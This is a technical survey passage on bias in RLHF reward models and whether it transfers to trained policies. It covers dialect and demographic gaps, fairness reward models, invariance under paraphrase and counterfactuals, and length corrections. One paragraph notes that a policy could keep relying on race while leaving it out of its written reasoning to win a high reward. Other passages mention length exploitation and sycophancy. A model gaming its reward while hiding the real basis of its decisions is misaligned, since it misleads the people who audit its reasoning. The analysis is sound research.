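Auditors have found group differences in nearly every reward model they have examined, but only some of these differences could affect a policy.

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* used academic fields as its demographic groups. The researchers took 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and computer science, and had eight reward models score the published abstracts as answers to a request for an abstract with a given title. For every reward model, average scores differed significantly between the two fields in at least 23 of the 28 pairs.

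This test assumes that abstracts are equally good in every field. Even if they are, the gaps are between scores for answers to different prompts, so they may not affect the policy. Physicists could have lower average scores than economists and still get equally good answers from the policy.

The paper also concludes that better reward models are fairer, because two high-ranking models had the smallest gaps relative to their average score. But that ratio depends on the zero point of a reward model's scores, which is arbitrary. One of the two models, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the second-largest test statistic for differences between fields.

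In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They translated the prompts and answers of 1,843 RewardBench items into the dialect, using rules that its speakers had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation, by an average of 4 points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model correctly favored a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favored the answer "1234" when the prompt left out "is".

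Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the translated answers lower, by 0.4 to 1.0 standard deviations of the paired differences. But on 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, nine models scored the African American Language version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

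The quality of the translations may explain part of the contrast. Students who spoke the dialect rated translations from one of the two sets of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so reward models may have penalized awkward writing as well as dialect. The human texts have a different weakness, since most were social media posts with no prompt.

For prompts in African American Language, every reward model scored answers in mainstream English higher than ones translated into the dialect. This result bears most directly on a policy because both answers respond to the same prompt, so the gap doesn't cancel. Optimization would tend to move replies toward mainstream English, by an amount that depends on β and on how often the reference policy replies in the dialect. It is unclear whether users would object. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that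 used it less desirable than one that used standard English.

The lower accuracy would weaken the training signal on prompts in the dialect, so optimization may improve answers less for users who write in it.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, examined nine reward models and nine personal attributes. They measured how often each model agreed with the choices of PRISM participants. The gap between the religious groups with the highest and lowest agreement ranged from 8 to 16 points across the models, and the gap between genders ranged from 1 to 6 points. When many groups are compared, the highest and lowest averages will differ partly by chance, especially if some groups are small. One model's 10-point gap between religions was not statistically significant.

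They then asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group would, and scored the answers. Answers from a non-religious perspective averaged −6.3, while Buddhist and folk-religious perspectives averaged −7.2. Answers from a non-binary perspective averaged −6.0, compared with about −5.5 for men and women. The questions were the same for each group, so these gaps could affect a policy. But the reward models scored GPT-4o's imitation of each group, not answers written by its members.

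The proposed remedy, Fair Reward Modeling, takes pairs of these answers and trains the reward model to give both the same score. If it succeeded for every pair, the two groups would have the same score distribution, which is a stronger condition than equal averages, and would keep their shares under optimization. For a reward model built on LLaMA-3.2-3B, the mean squared difference between paired scores fell from 2.67 to 0.45. The average gap in agreement with PRISM participants fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points.

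The same model also became less accurate, falling from 85% to 74% on difficult chat comparisons and from 95% to 86% on reasoning. Li and colleagues note that a model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly fair by this measure. Some of the measured gain in fairness may therefore come from smaller score differences in general, which would have the same effect on a policy as a larger β. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy.

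### Evidence from trained policies

Only a few researchers have examined whether a reward model's treatment of groups carries over to the policy. Song (2025), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the small model Phi-1.5 and concluded that biases in reward models can propagate into the trained model. This is direct evidence that transfer is possible, but it comes from one small model and doesn't establish how common or strong the effect is. The journal article from the same project leaves out the experiment and describes propagation only as a possibility.

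In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found a case where a reward model's bias did not carry over to the policy. They used the reward model behind the chat model Starling to score answers to 554 questions such as "Which country has the best flag?", with each of 181 countries as the answer. On average, it ranked 99.4% of the other countries below the United States. For the 21 countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking closely matched that of US adults (rank correlation 0.93).

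Ryan and colleagues ranked countries by the probability Starling itself assigned to each answer. This ranking correlated only weakly with the reward model's and was much closer to that of the pretrained model from which the developers had built Starling.

An exact KL-optimal policy would reflect the reward model's preferences on every prompt. Real training changes the policy only on the training prompts and on other prompts to which those changes generalize. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries were too unlike the training prompts for the reward to have an effect. An audit that finds reward model bias on prompts unlike those used in training may therefore overstate the risk of bias in the policy, unless later training includes such prompts.

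Their tests on dialects show a disparity with a different origin. Models read transcripts of a word-guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to guess the word. Before any post-training, accuracy was low and differed by about 1 percentage point between dialects. Afterwards, the gap was as large as 17 points.

Most of the disparity between dialects appeared during supervised fine-tuning. In the lineage that led to Starling, that stage raised accuracy by 36 points for American English, 28 for Nigerian English and 20 for Indian English. The later preference training had much smaller effects. In another model, Zephyr, preference training significantly improved performance only on American English. Every group benefited from post-training, so the disparity came from unequal gains. Since supervised fine-tuning produces the reference policy, preference training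 would have started from an unequal policy even if the reward had treated dialects identically.

Optimization can also reduce a disparity. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) examined whether OpenAI's models answer differently depending on the user's name. The researchers sent the same request with a typically male or female name attached, and a language model judged whether the difference between the two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. To allow for random variation, they subtracted the rate of differences that went against the stereotype. In four models, this bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before.

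One of their examples suggests that reinforcement learning can shrink differences between groups even if the reward doesn't account for fairness. Asked "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o-mini gave "Melissa" an answer about adults and infants and "Anthony" one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After reinforcement learning, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. When a question has a single good answer, rewarding that answer pushes the responses for every group toward it.

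Open-ended requests don't have this protection. The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% over all English prompts but above 2% when GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, wrote stories. The judge's ratings agreed closely with people's for gender and less closely for race. The comparison also doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because it contrasts each finished model with an earlier version without varying the reward.

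### Rewards for fair reasoning

A developer can also reward fairness directly. In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) generated about 255,000 reasoning steps in response to BBQ questions and had GPT-4o-mini label each one as biased or unbiased. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model to predict the labels. On 100 sampled steps, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels 75% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88% of the time.

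To make a decision, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The fairness reward model gives chain k a score r_k, the average of its steps' scores. The answers then vote with weights

$$w_k=\frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{32} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

This method applies the KL-optimal formula to a sample, with the temperature τ in place of β, and then chooses the answer with the most weight. In one example, a chain that treats race as irrelevant scores 0.93, and one that cites it as a risk factor scores 0.70. At the usual setting of τ = 0.2, the fairer chain gets about three times as much weight as the other. At τ = 0.01, it gets about ten billion times as much.

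Hall and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using the output versions of equalized odds and of equal opportunity, which compares only the rates of correct positive decisions. The first task was to predict which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend. The gap between Black and white defendants in false predictions of reoffending fell by 25–75%, with no significant loss of accuracy. The second was to judge the toxicity of comments that mention Christians or Muslims. The equalized odds gap fell by more than 10 points from above 60, while accuracy rose by about 4 points. The third was to identify people's occupations from biographies, and the gender gap fell by more than 20%.

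Simple majority voting over the same 32 chains didn't have this effect and sometimes widened the gaps. The gains therefore came from the weights, not from the larger number of samples. Lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.2 narrowed the gaps on all three tasks. Lowering it further to 0.01 helped on two of them but not on the toxicity task.

This reward does not compare groups, so it does not guarantee parity, and its effect on parity has to be measured. Reasoning that never mentions race can still lead to different error rates between groups, for instance if it relies on the number of prior charges and that number differs between them. With Mistral-7B as the reasoning model, the method narrowed the equalized odds gap on COMPAS but left a larger equal opportunity gap than majority voting did.

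The reward model's scores also depend more on the words in a chain than on how the chain uses them. One chain mentioned a racial correlation but based its conclusion on other grounds, while another based its conclusion on the defendant's race. Their scores were almost identical, at 0.744 and 0.745. GPT-4o-mini made a similar error when labeling the training data, sometimes marking a step as biased merely because it repeated a group's name from the question.

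Such errors matter little when the reward model only weights 32 chains that the language model would have written anyway. They could matter more if developers trained a policy on the scores, because the policy could still rely on race and get a high reward by leaving it out of its written reasoning. Hall and colleagues did not train a policy, but Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) did in *BiasGRPO*, to reduce social bias. They describe the reward for this task as subjective and highly variable because bias, unlike a mathematics problem, has no single correct answer to check against.

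## Whether an indifferent reward model gives an indifferent policy

Exact invariance constrains the score of every answer, whereas calibration and group parity concern only averages. Even so, a policy trained on an invariant reward keeps the reference policy's tendencies, and a feature that does not affect the reward can still become more common.

### Changes to the answer

Let T be a change that should not matter, such as turning a bulleted list into prose with the same content. Suppose the reward model always gives y and T(y) the same score. The KL-optimal formula then multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, exp(r/β)/Z(x), which cancels:

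$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(T(y)\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(T(y)\mid x)}$$

If the reference policy writes the list nine times as often as the prose, so does the optimized policy, at every β. Best-of-N also keeps this ratio if it breaks ties at random.

To remove the habit of writing lists, the reward has to favor prose, just as the method of GX-Chen and colleagues gives rarer answers higher rewards. In this example, prose would need a bonus of 0.22 at β = 0.1, or 2.2 at β = 1, to become as common as lists. A reward model with this bonus would fail an invariance test.

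### How an ignored feature can spread

The preserved odds are those between two versions of the same content. Lists can still become more or less common overall, because optimization changes which content the policy produces.

Suppose half of the reference policy's answers have good content and half have poor content. The policy uses lists in 90% of the good answers and 50% of the poor ones, so lists appear in 70% of all answers. The reward is 1 for good content and 0 for poor content, whatever the format.

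| | Good content | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 70% |
| β = 1 | 73% | 79% |
| β = 0.5 | 88% | 85% |
| β = 0.2 | 99% | 90% |

The share of lists stays at 90% among good answers and 50% among poor ones, so lists become more common overall only because good answers do. To hold lists at 70% overall, a developer would have to penalize them, by 0.26 points at β = 0.2 according to the penalty formula of Shapira and colleagues, and the reward would no longer be invariant.

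Changing the format of an answer never changes its reward, but reference answers with lists have an average reward of 0.64 and those without have 0.17. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that the reward model is biased toward lists. The proper test is to score the same content in both formats.

That test is not always possible. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that it is very hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50. It therefore uses a weaker condition, that the score be statistically independent of the irrelevant feature. Its causal diagram implies that every invariant reward model meets this condition, but the list example does not fit that diagram. In that example, lists are correlated with good content, so a reward model could make its scores independent of lists only by misjudging content.

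The paper acknowledges that independence also doesn't guarantee invariance. A reward model could score lists higher in answers about science and prose higher in answers about history, and still give lists and prose the same overall distribution of scores. The optimized policy would then use lists for science and prose for history.

### Changes to the prompt

Now keep the answer fixed and change the prompt, for instance by replacing the name Anna with Maria. Call the two prompts x and x′, and suppose that every answer has the same score under both. Dividing one KL-optimal formula by the other gives

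$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y\mid x')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x')}\cdot\frac{Z(x')}{Z(x)}$$

If the reference policy gives each answer the same probability under both prompts, the two normalizers are equal and so are the optimized policies. Conversely, if the optimized policies are equal, the ratio of an answer's reference probabilities under the two prompts must be the same for every answer. Each set of probabilities sums to 1, so that ratio must be 1. Equal rewards therefore give equal policies only if the reference policy already doesn't depend on the name.

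If the reference policy is not indifferent, optimizing an indifferent reward can even widen the gap in percentage points. Suppose the reference policy gives a detailed answer to Anna 10% of the time and to Maria 5% of the time, and the reward model scores detailed answers 0.3 higher for both.

| | Detailed answers, Anna | Detailed answers, Maria | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 5% | 5 |
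| β = 0.1 | 69% | 51% | 18 |
| β = 0.05 | 98% | 96% | 2 |

As in the career-advice example, the odds ratio stays the same throughout, here at about 2.1.

### Symmetric problems, ties and the reference policy

A standard result in reinforcement learning seems to promise more. Imagine a robot arm that picks up objects from a table. If someone rotates all the objects by 90 degrees, the best grasp rotates by 90 degrees too. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general rule. Let g be a transformation, such as a rotation, that acts on both situations s and actions a. If the rewards and the effects of actions are the same after the transformation, then

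$$R(gs,ga)=R(s,a)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^{*}(gs)=g\,\pi^{*}(s)$$

A policy with the property on the right is called equivariant. For a language model, the prompt is the situation and the answer is the action, so a reward model that is indifferent to names would seem to guarantee a policy that is also indifferent to them.

This guarantee is weaker when several actions tie for best. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) establishes only that at least one optimal policy is equivariant, and the proof in *Reflex* (2026) shows why. If an action is among the best in a situation, its transformed version is among the best in the transformed situation, so the set of best actions is symmetric. A policy can still choose asymmetrically among tied actions and be optimal, but choosing uniformly at random from the set always gives a symmetric policy.

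Sometimes a policy has to be random to be symmetric. Suppose a robot faces a pillar straight ahead and can pass it equally well on either side. The situation is its own mirror image, so always going left or always going right is optimal but not symmetric. Changing an answer from a list to prose is a similar case, because the prompt stays the same and both versions earn the same reward. The policy therefore earns the same reward however it divides probability between them.

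The KL penalty settles the division. For a given prompt, the objective is equal to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta H(\pi)$$

where H is the policy's entropy. The quantity in brackets acts as the real reward, and it includes the reference policy's preferences. Two answers with equal scores tie on this quantity only if they are also equally likely under the reference policy.

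The symmetry result holds if both the reward and the reference policy are symmetric. Applying the symmetry to the KL-optimal policy then produces a policy with the same objective value, and since the KL-optimal policy is unique, the two must be identical. The reference policy matters even when β is very small, because as β approaches zero, the KL-optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the top-scoring answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged.

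Even when a symmetric optimum exists, an algorithm may not reach it. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) shows that some algorithms are guaranteed to reach it if they start from symmetric functions and make no approximation errors. Language-model training meets neither condition exactly.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way approximation can change the odds that exact optimization preserves. If a model cannot represent the exact optimum, training can only reach imperfect policies, and when β is small, a slight advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the reference policy. Suppose a policy that writes only lists is correct 99% of the time, while one that keeps the original mix of formats is correct 95% of the time. If dropping prose adds 0.1 nats of KL divergence, the list-only policy has the higher objective whenever β is below 0.4.

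### Reward models trained on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for invariance to paraphrase. A language model, Llama-3-70B, rewrote every answer y in the training data as a paraphrase ỹ. With s as the human rating, training then minimized

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with α = 10, so the second term penalized unequal scores for an answer and its paraphrase. Paraphrasing the prompts as well had worked less well in early trials. The table gives the share of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly on RewardBench and on the altered inputs of reWordBench, which also include typos, irrelevant text and changed formats.

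| Category | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in accuracy from original to altered inputs shrank in every category, and by about half in the two chat categories. Part of this reduction came from lower accuracy on the original inputs. In the safety category all of it did, because accuracy on the altered inputs also fell.

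The benefit extended to kinds of alteration that the training had not covered, but for paraphrases it varied by category. The loss from paraphrasing fell from 11.8 to 3.9 points for safety, hardly changed for difficult chat, and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 points for reasoning.

Wu and colleagues then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the starting model on answers picked this way. A language-model judge preferred the answers produced using the paraphrase-trained reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. To check that the judge wasn't just favoring longer answers, they repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were then 58% and 57% for best-of-64 on two sets of prompts and 52% for the fine-tuned model. Each of these win rates comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so its standard error is 3 to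 5 points and the 52% could easily be due to chance.

These are gains in average quality. A reward model less easily swayed by wording should choose better content, and the results suggest that this one did. The researchers did not test whether the fine-tuned model answered a prompt and its paraphrase the same way, and the preserved-odds result gives no reason to expect that it would.

### Reward models trained on counterfactuals

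Other researchers try to teach a reward model which features matter without listing those that don't. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh et al., 2025) adds two kinds of artificial comparison to the training data. In the first, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the better version is labeled as preferred. In the second, two answers are paired with an unrelated question, which makes both useless, and they are labeled as a tie.

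With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. The new reward model was also more accurate on 21 of 23 kinds of altered input. But its accuracy still fell by 20% from the original to the altered inputs, compared with 22% for RRM, so most of its advantage came from better ranking in general. Training on ties may also have less effect than intended, because a reward model can satisfy them by detecting that both answers are off topic and still favor length or polish when answers are on topic.

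Srivastava and colleagues used best-of-N to compare the new reward model with a standard one on 2,985 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| N | New reward model wins | Standard wins | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 14% | 58% | 67% |
| 8 | 34% | 17% | 48% | 67% |
| 16 | 40% | 21% | 40% | 66% |
| 32 | 45% | 22% | 33% | 67% |

They interpret the new reward model's rising number of wins as evidence of robustness to rare irrelevant features, which appear more often at large N. However, the standard reward model's wins rose in the same proportion. The two models disagreed more often as N grew, but the new model did not become more likely to win a given disagreement.

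In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the reward model's structure instead. They split its internal representation of an answer into two parts and let the score depend on only one. They trained a second predictor to recover people's preferences from the other part, and trained the representation to make that predictor fail. They aimed to confine irrelevant features such as length to the part that doesn't affect the score. But these objectives use only preference data, so they cannot by themselves distinguish a cause of people's preferences from a feature that merely predicts them.

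The new reward model did produce better policies. After PPO on mathematics problems, average accuracy was 74.0% with the new reward model and 67.8% with a standard one, compared with 66.9% before PPO. On five other sets of problems, the averages were 89.6%, 83.1% and 80.0%, in the same order. In dialogue, with a language model as judge, the new policy won 55% of comparisons with the standard one, lost 12% and tied the rest.

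Yang and colleagues tested invariance only on the reward model. In one test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They then added it to a random 30% of each kind of test answer. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy was 11.4 points lower for the standard reward model and 1.7 points lower for the new one.

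These reward models were initialized from a language model trained to open 80% of its answers with the same phrase. If a developer used that language model as the reference policy, a reward model whose scores did not depend on the phrase at all would pass the test, but the optimized policy would still use the phrase in about 80% of its answers, or more if the phrase happened to accompany good content.

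### A direct test of the policy

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, measured invariance in the policy itself. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race (Black or white) or gender (female or male). Using guidelines developed with domain experts, a language model labelled 1,737 of the pairs as ones where the difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

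They first checked the reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, by scoring the same answers under both prompts of a pair. None of the answers contained words for race or gender.

| | Average advantage of the white or male prompt | For answers written to that prompt | For answers written to the Black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

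The difference between the last two columns does not cancel within each prompt, unlike the constant advantage of 0.24. It means the reward model gives higher rewards to answers that fit the race or gender in the prompt, even when the request gives no reason for this. If every answer had the average advantage for its column, the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds ratio between the two kinds of answer by about 6 for race and 18 for gender.

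Demir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person, so that the reference policy would be nearly invariant. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on pairs that call for the same answer. Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but less invariant. Of the five training methods compared, it produced the largest gap between groups in yes/no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. It also received the lowest scores from language-model judges that checked for stereotypes, differences in tone and needless remarks about race or gender.

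One of the alternative methods makes the reward exactly invariant. Let τ swap the words for race or gender in an answer, turning "she" into "he" and so on. The method scores each answer under both prompts and takes the average:

$$r_{\text{pair}}(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r(x,y)+r(x',\tau(y))\big]$$

Because applying τ twice restores the original text, an answer to x and its swapped version under x′ always get the same reward. If the reference policy were perfectly symmetric, the KL-optimal policy would be symmetric too. In practice, the method reduced stereotypes and differences in tone. Like all the alternatives, though, it only slowed the loss of invariance.

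Small asymmetries in the starting model may have grown, as in the example of Anna and Maria. GRPO also adds asymmetry, because it samples separate answers for each prompt and rescales their rewards by the spread within that sample. The KL penalty was weak (β = 0.001), so it did little to keep the policy near its starting point.

Some of the low scores may not reflect a lack of invariance. The policy trained on averaged rewards added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender, which Demir and colleagues suspect scored well under both prompts. A policy that added mirror-image commentary for each group would satisfy the formal definition of invariance, but the judges would still mark it down. The judges also saw only one answer at a time, so they had to imagine how the other group's answer would differ.

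The method the judges scored highest compares the two sets of answers directly. Under each prompt, it averages the rewards of the answers written for that prompt and, separately, those of the answers written for the other prompt, after swapping their words with τ. It then adjusts the policy to bring the two averages closer together. Gaps of 0.41 to 0.97 points remained after training. Doubling the strength of the adjustment narrowed the gap in yes/no decisions but lowered both the reward and the judges' scores.

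Another method penalized differences between the policy's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. The trained policy did well on multiple-choice tests, but in free text it inserted short phrases about race or gender, and its answers to the two prompts started alike and then diverged. Doing well on multiple-choice tests therefore doesn't show that a policy will treat the two prompts alike when it writes a full answer.

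## What the policy does after one bias is removed from the reward

Few debiasing methods make a reward model exactly invariant to an unwanted feature. Most remove the correlation between the feature and the score, as measured on an audit distribution. Researchers have studied length the most, and have found that a corrected reward model can pass a length test while the policy trained on it still drifts in length or changes in some other way.

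### Early work on length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on long-form questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). To separate the effect of length from other changes, they compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. They also trained reward models on data in which the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer.

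| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Tokens per answer after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Reward–length correlation, ordinary data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Reward–length correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model accuracy, ordinary data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
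| Reward model accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Training on a reward for length alone worked about as well as training on the learned reward. Language-model judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting models in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for ordinary PPO. The judges' bias toward length can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than those from the policy trained on length (141 tokens compared with 118).

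Singhal and colleagues also tried four changes to PPO: strengthening the KL penalty, adding a length penalty, rescaling rewards and removing very long answers. These usually limited how much answers lengthened, but answers were still longer than the starting model's in every run that trained successfully. Balancing the data removed most of the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT and Stack, but left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance. The policies trained on balanced reward models won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

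*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds the correction into the reward model, which has two outputs whose sum predicts human preferences. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and developers discard the length output before optimizing the policy. The remaining score had almost no correlation with length. Because judges may favor long answers, the researchers compared policies at the same average length, and policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained on an ordinary reward model. They also did better than policies trained with a fixed penalty per token. The right size for such a penalty depends on the covariance between reward and length, which changes with the policy's answers.

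Later tests of this method were less favorable. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 replication by Bu and colleagues, in which the corrected policy's answers were shorter than an uncorrected policy's, at 206 tokens against 261, but it won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%. The replication compared policies at the same training step, not at the same answer length, so it doesn't directly contradict the original result.

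### Removing a feature by projection

Lamparth and colleagues describe such corrections with one formula. Let φ be a list of an answer's features, such as its length and its stated confidence. They recommend measuring features and scores as deviations from their averages for each prompt, since a shift shared by all answers to a prompt cancels out. The linear reliance of a reward r on the features, under an audit distribution μ, is then

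$$g(r;\mu)=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\phi\, r]$$

These are ordinary regression coefficients. To correct for feature i, a developer subtracts its estimated contribution:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

If the developer repeats the regression on the same audit data, the coefficient of feature i is exactly zero and the other coefficients are unchanged. The correction therefore always passes a test for feature i if the test uses the data the correction was fitted to.

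A linear correction that removes the correlation between reward and length on the audited answers can leave a correlation on other answers if the true effect of length is not linear. Suppose the audit contains equal numbers of 200-, 400- and 600-word answers, to which the reward model gives length bonuses of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The best-fitting line rises by 0.1 per 100 words. Subtracting 0.1 per 100 words leaves bonuses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, which have no correlation with length. But if a reference policy writes 200- and 400-word answers equally often, the KL-optimal policy at β = 0.1 writes 400-word answers 88% of the time, so its answers are longer on average than the reference policy's. If the reference policy instead writes 400- and 600-word answers equally often, the optimized policy also writes 400-word answers 88% of the time, which makes its answers shorter on average.

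The correction can also change features it doesn't target. If the features are jointly normal under the reference policy and the reward is linear in them, removing a length coefficient of a changes the average of any other feature j in the optimized policy's answers by

$$\Delta_j=-\frac{a}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\text{length},\,\phi_j)$$

By the covariance identity, subtracting a term from the reward also shifts the traits that covary with that term. If a model writes longer answers when it hedges, length and expressed confidence covary negatively, so removing the reward for length makes the policy sound more confident.

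Length also appears linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. They found no reliable link with length when they instead used the models' separate yes/no verdicts to identify sycophancy.

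### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy optimized on the original reward with one optimized on the corrected reward. They look at changes in true quality and in spurious features other than the one the correction targets. A feature is spurious if it makes no difference to true quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

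| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would help. Or the feature may have indicated real quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer, in which case even a partial correction does harm. Developers can tell which cause applies by trying several partial corrections.

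The outcome can also depend on which audit data the developer used to fit the correction. In one example that Lamparth and colleagues work out, the reward depends quadratically on length. The measured reliance on length is +1.0 when the audit answers are of average length and −1.4 when they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter. The correction based on the first value lowers true quality and the one based on the second raises it, although the reward model and the reference policy are the same in both cases.

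### Why an audit score cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish among success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for ranking accuracy, calibration, reliance on any feature and any combination of these, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every audited answer.

The reward in the proof is the sum of length, confidence and quality, but only quality matters. The three are independent in the audit data, so the correction subtracts length and leaves the other two unchanged. The proof compares four reference policies that differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality, and everything else stays fixed. The table gives the effect of the correction at β = 1, in standard deviations.

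| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every audit score is the same in all four rows, because the audit data, the rewards and the correction are the same.

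"Substitution" here means any change, in either direction, in an untargeted spurious feature. The name is misleading for the third row because it suggests that the policy exploits confidence in place of length, when the policy becomes less confident. Confidence would rise if it were negatively correlated with length.

The theorem also depends on the audit data being separate from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who uses the reference policy's own answers and knows β can estimate the outcome before training by the same reweighting used for calibration, though with the same weakness under strong optimization. Public benchmarks use fixed answers from other models, so the theorem applies fully to them.

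Benchmark accuracy can still be a fair guide, on average, to the quality of the results. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the results under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. However, reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of substantially different quality.

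A correction can also change the spread of the scores. This acts like a change in β, and ranking tests don't detect it. Subtracting a feature usually narrows the spread but can widen it if the feature had been offsetting others. In one example from Lamparth and colleagues, removing length raises the standard deviation of the reward by 26%, which strengthens optimization as much as lowering β by a fifth. They therefore recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after a correction.

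### A length penalty during training

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting. They tested the policies on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that models answer in their own words.

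| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
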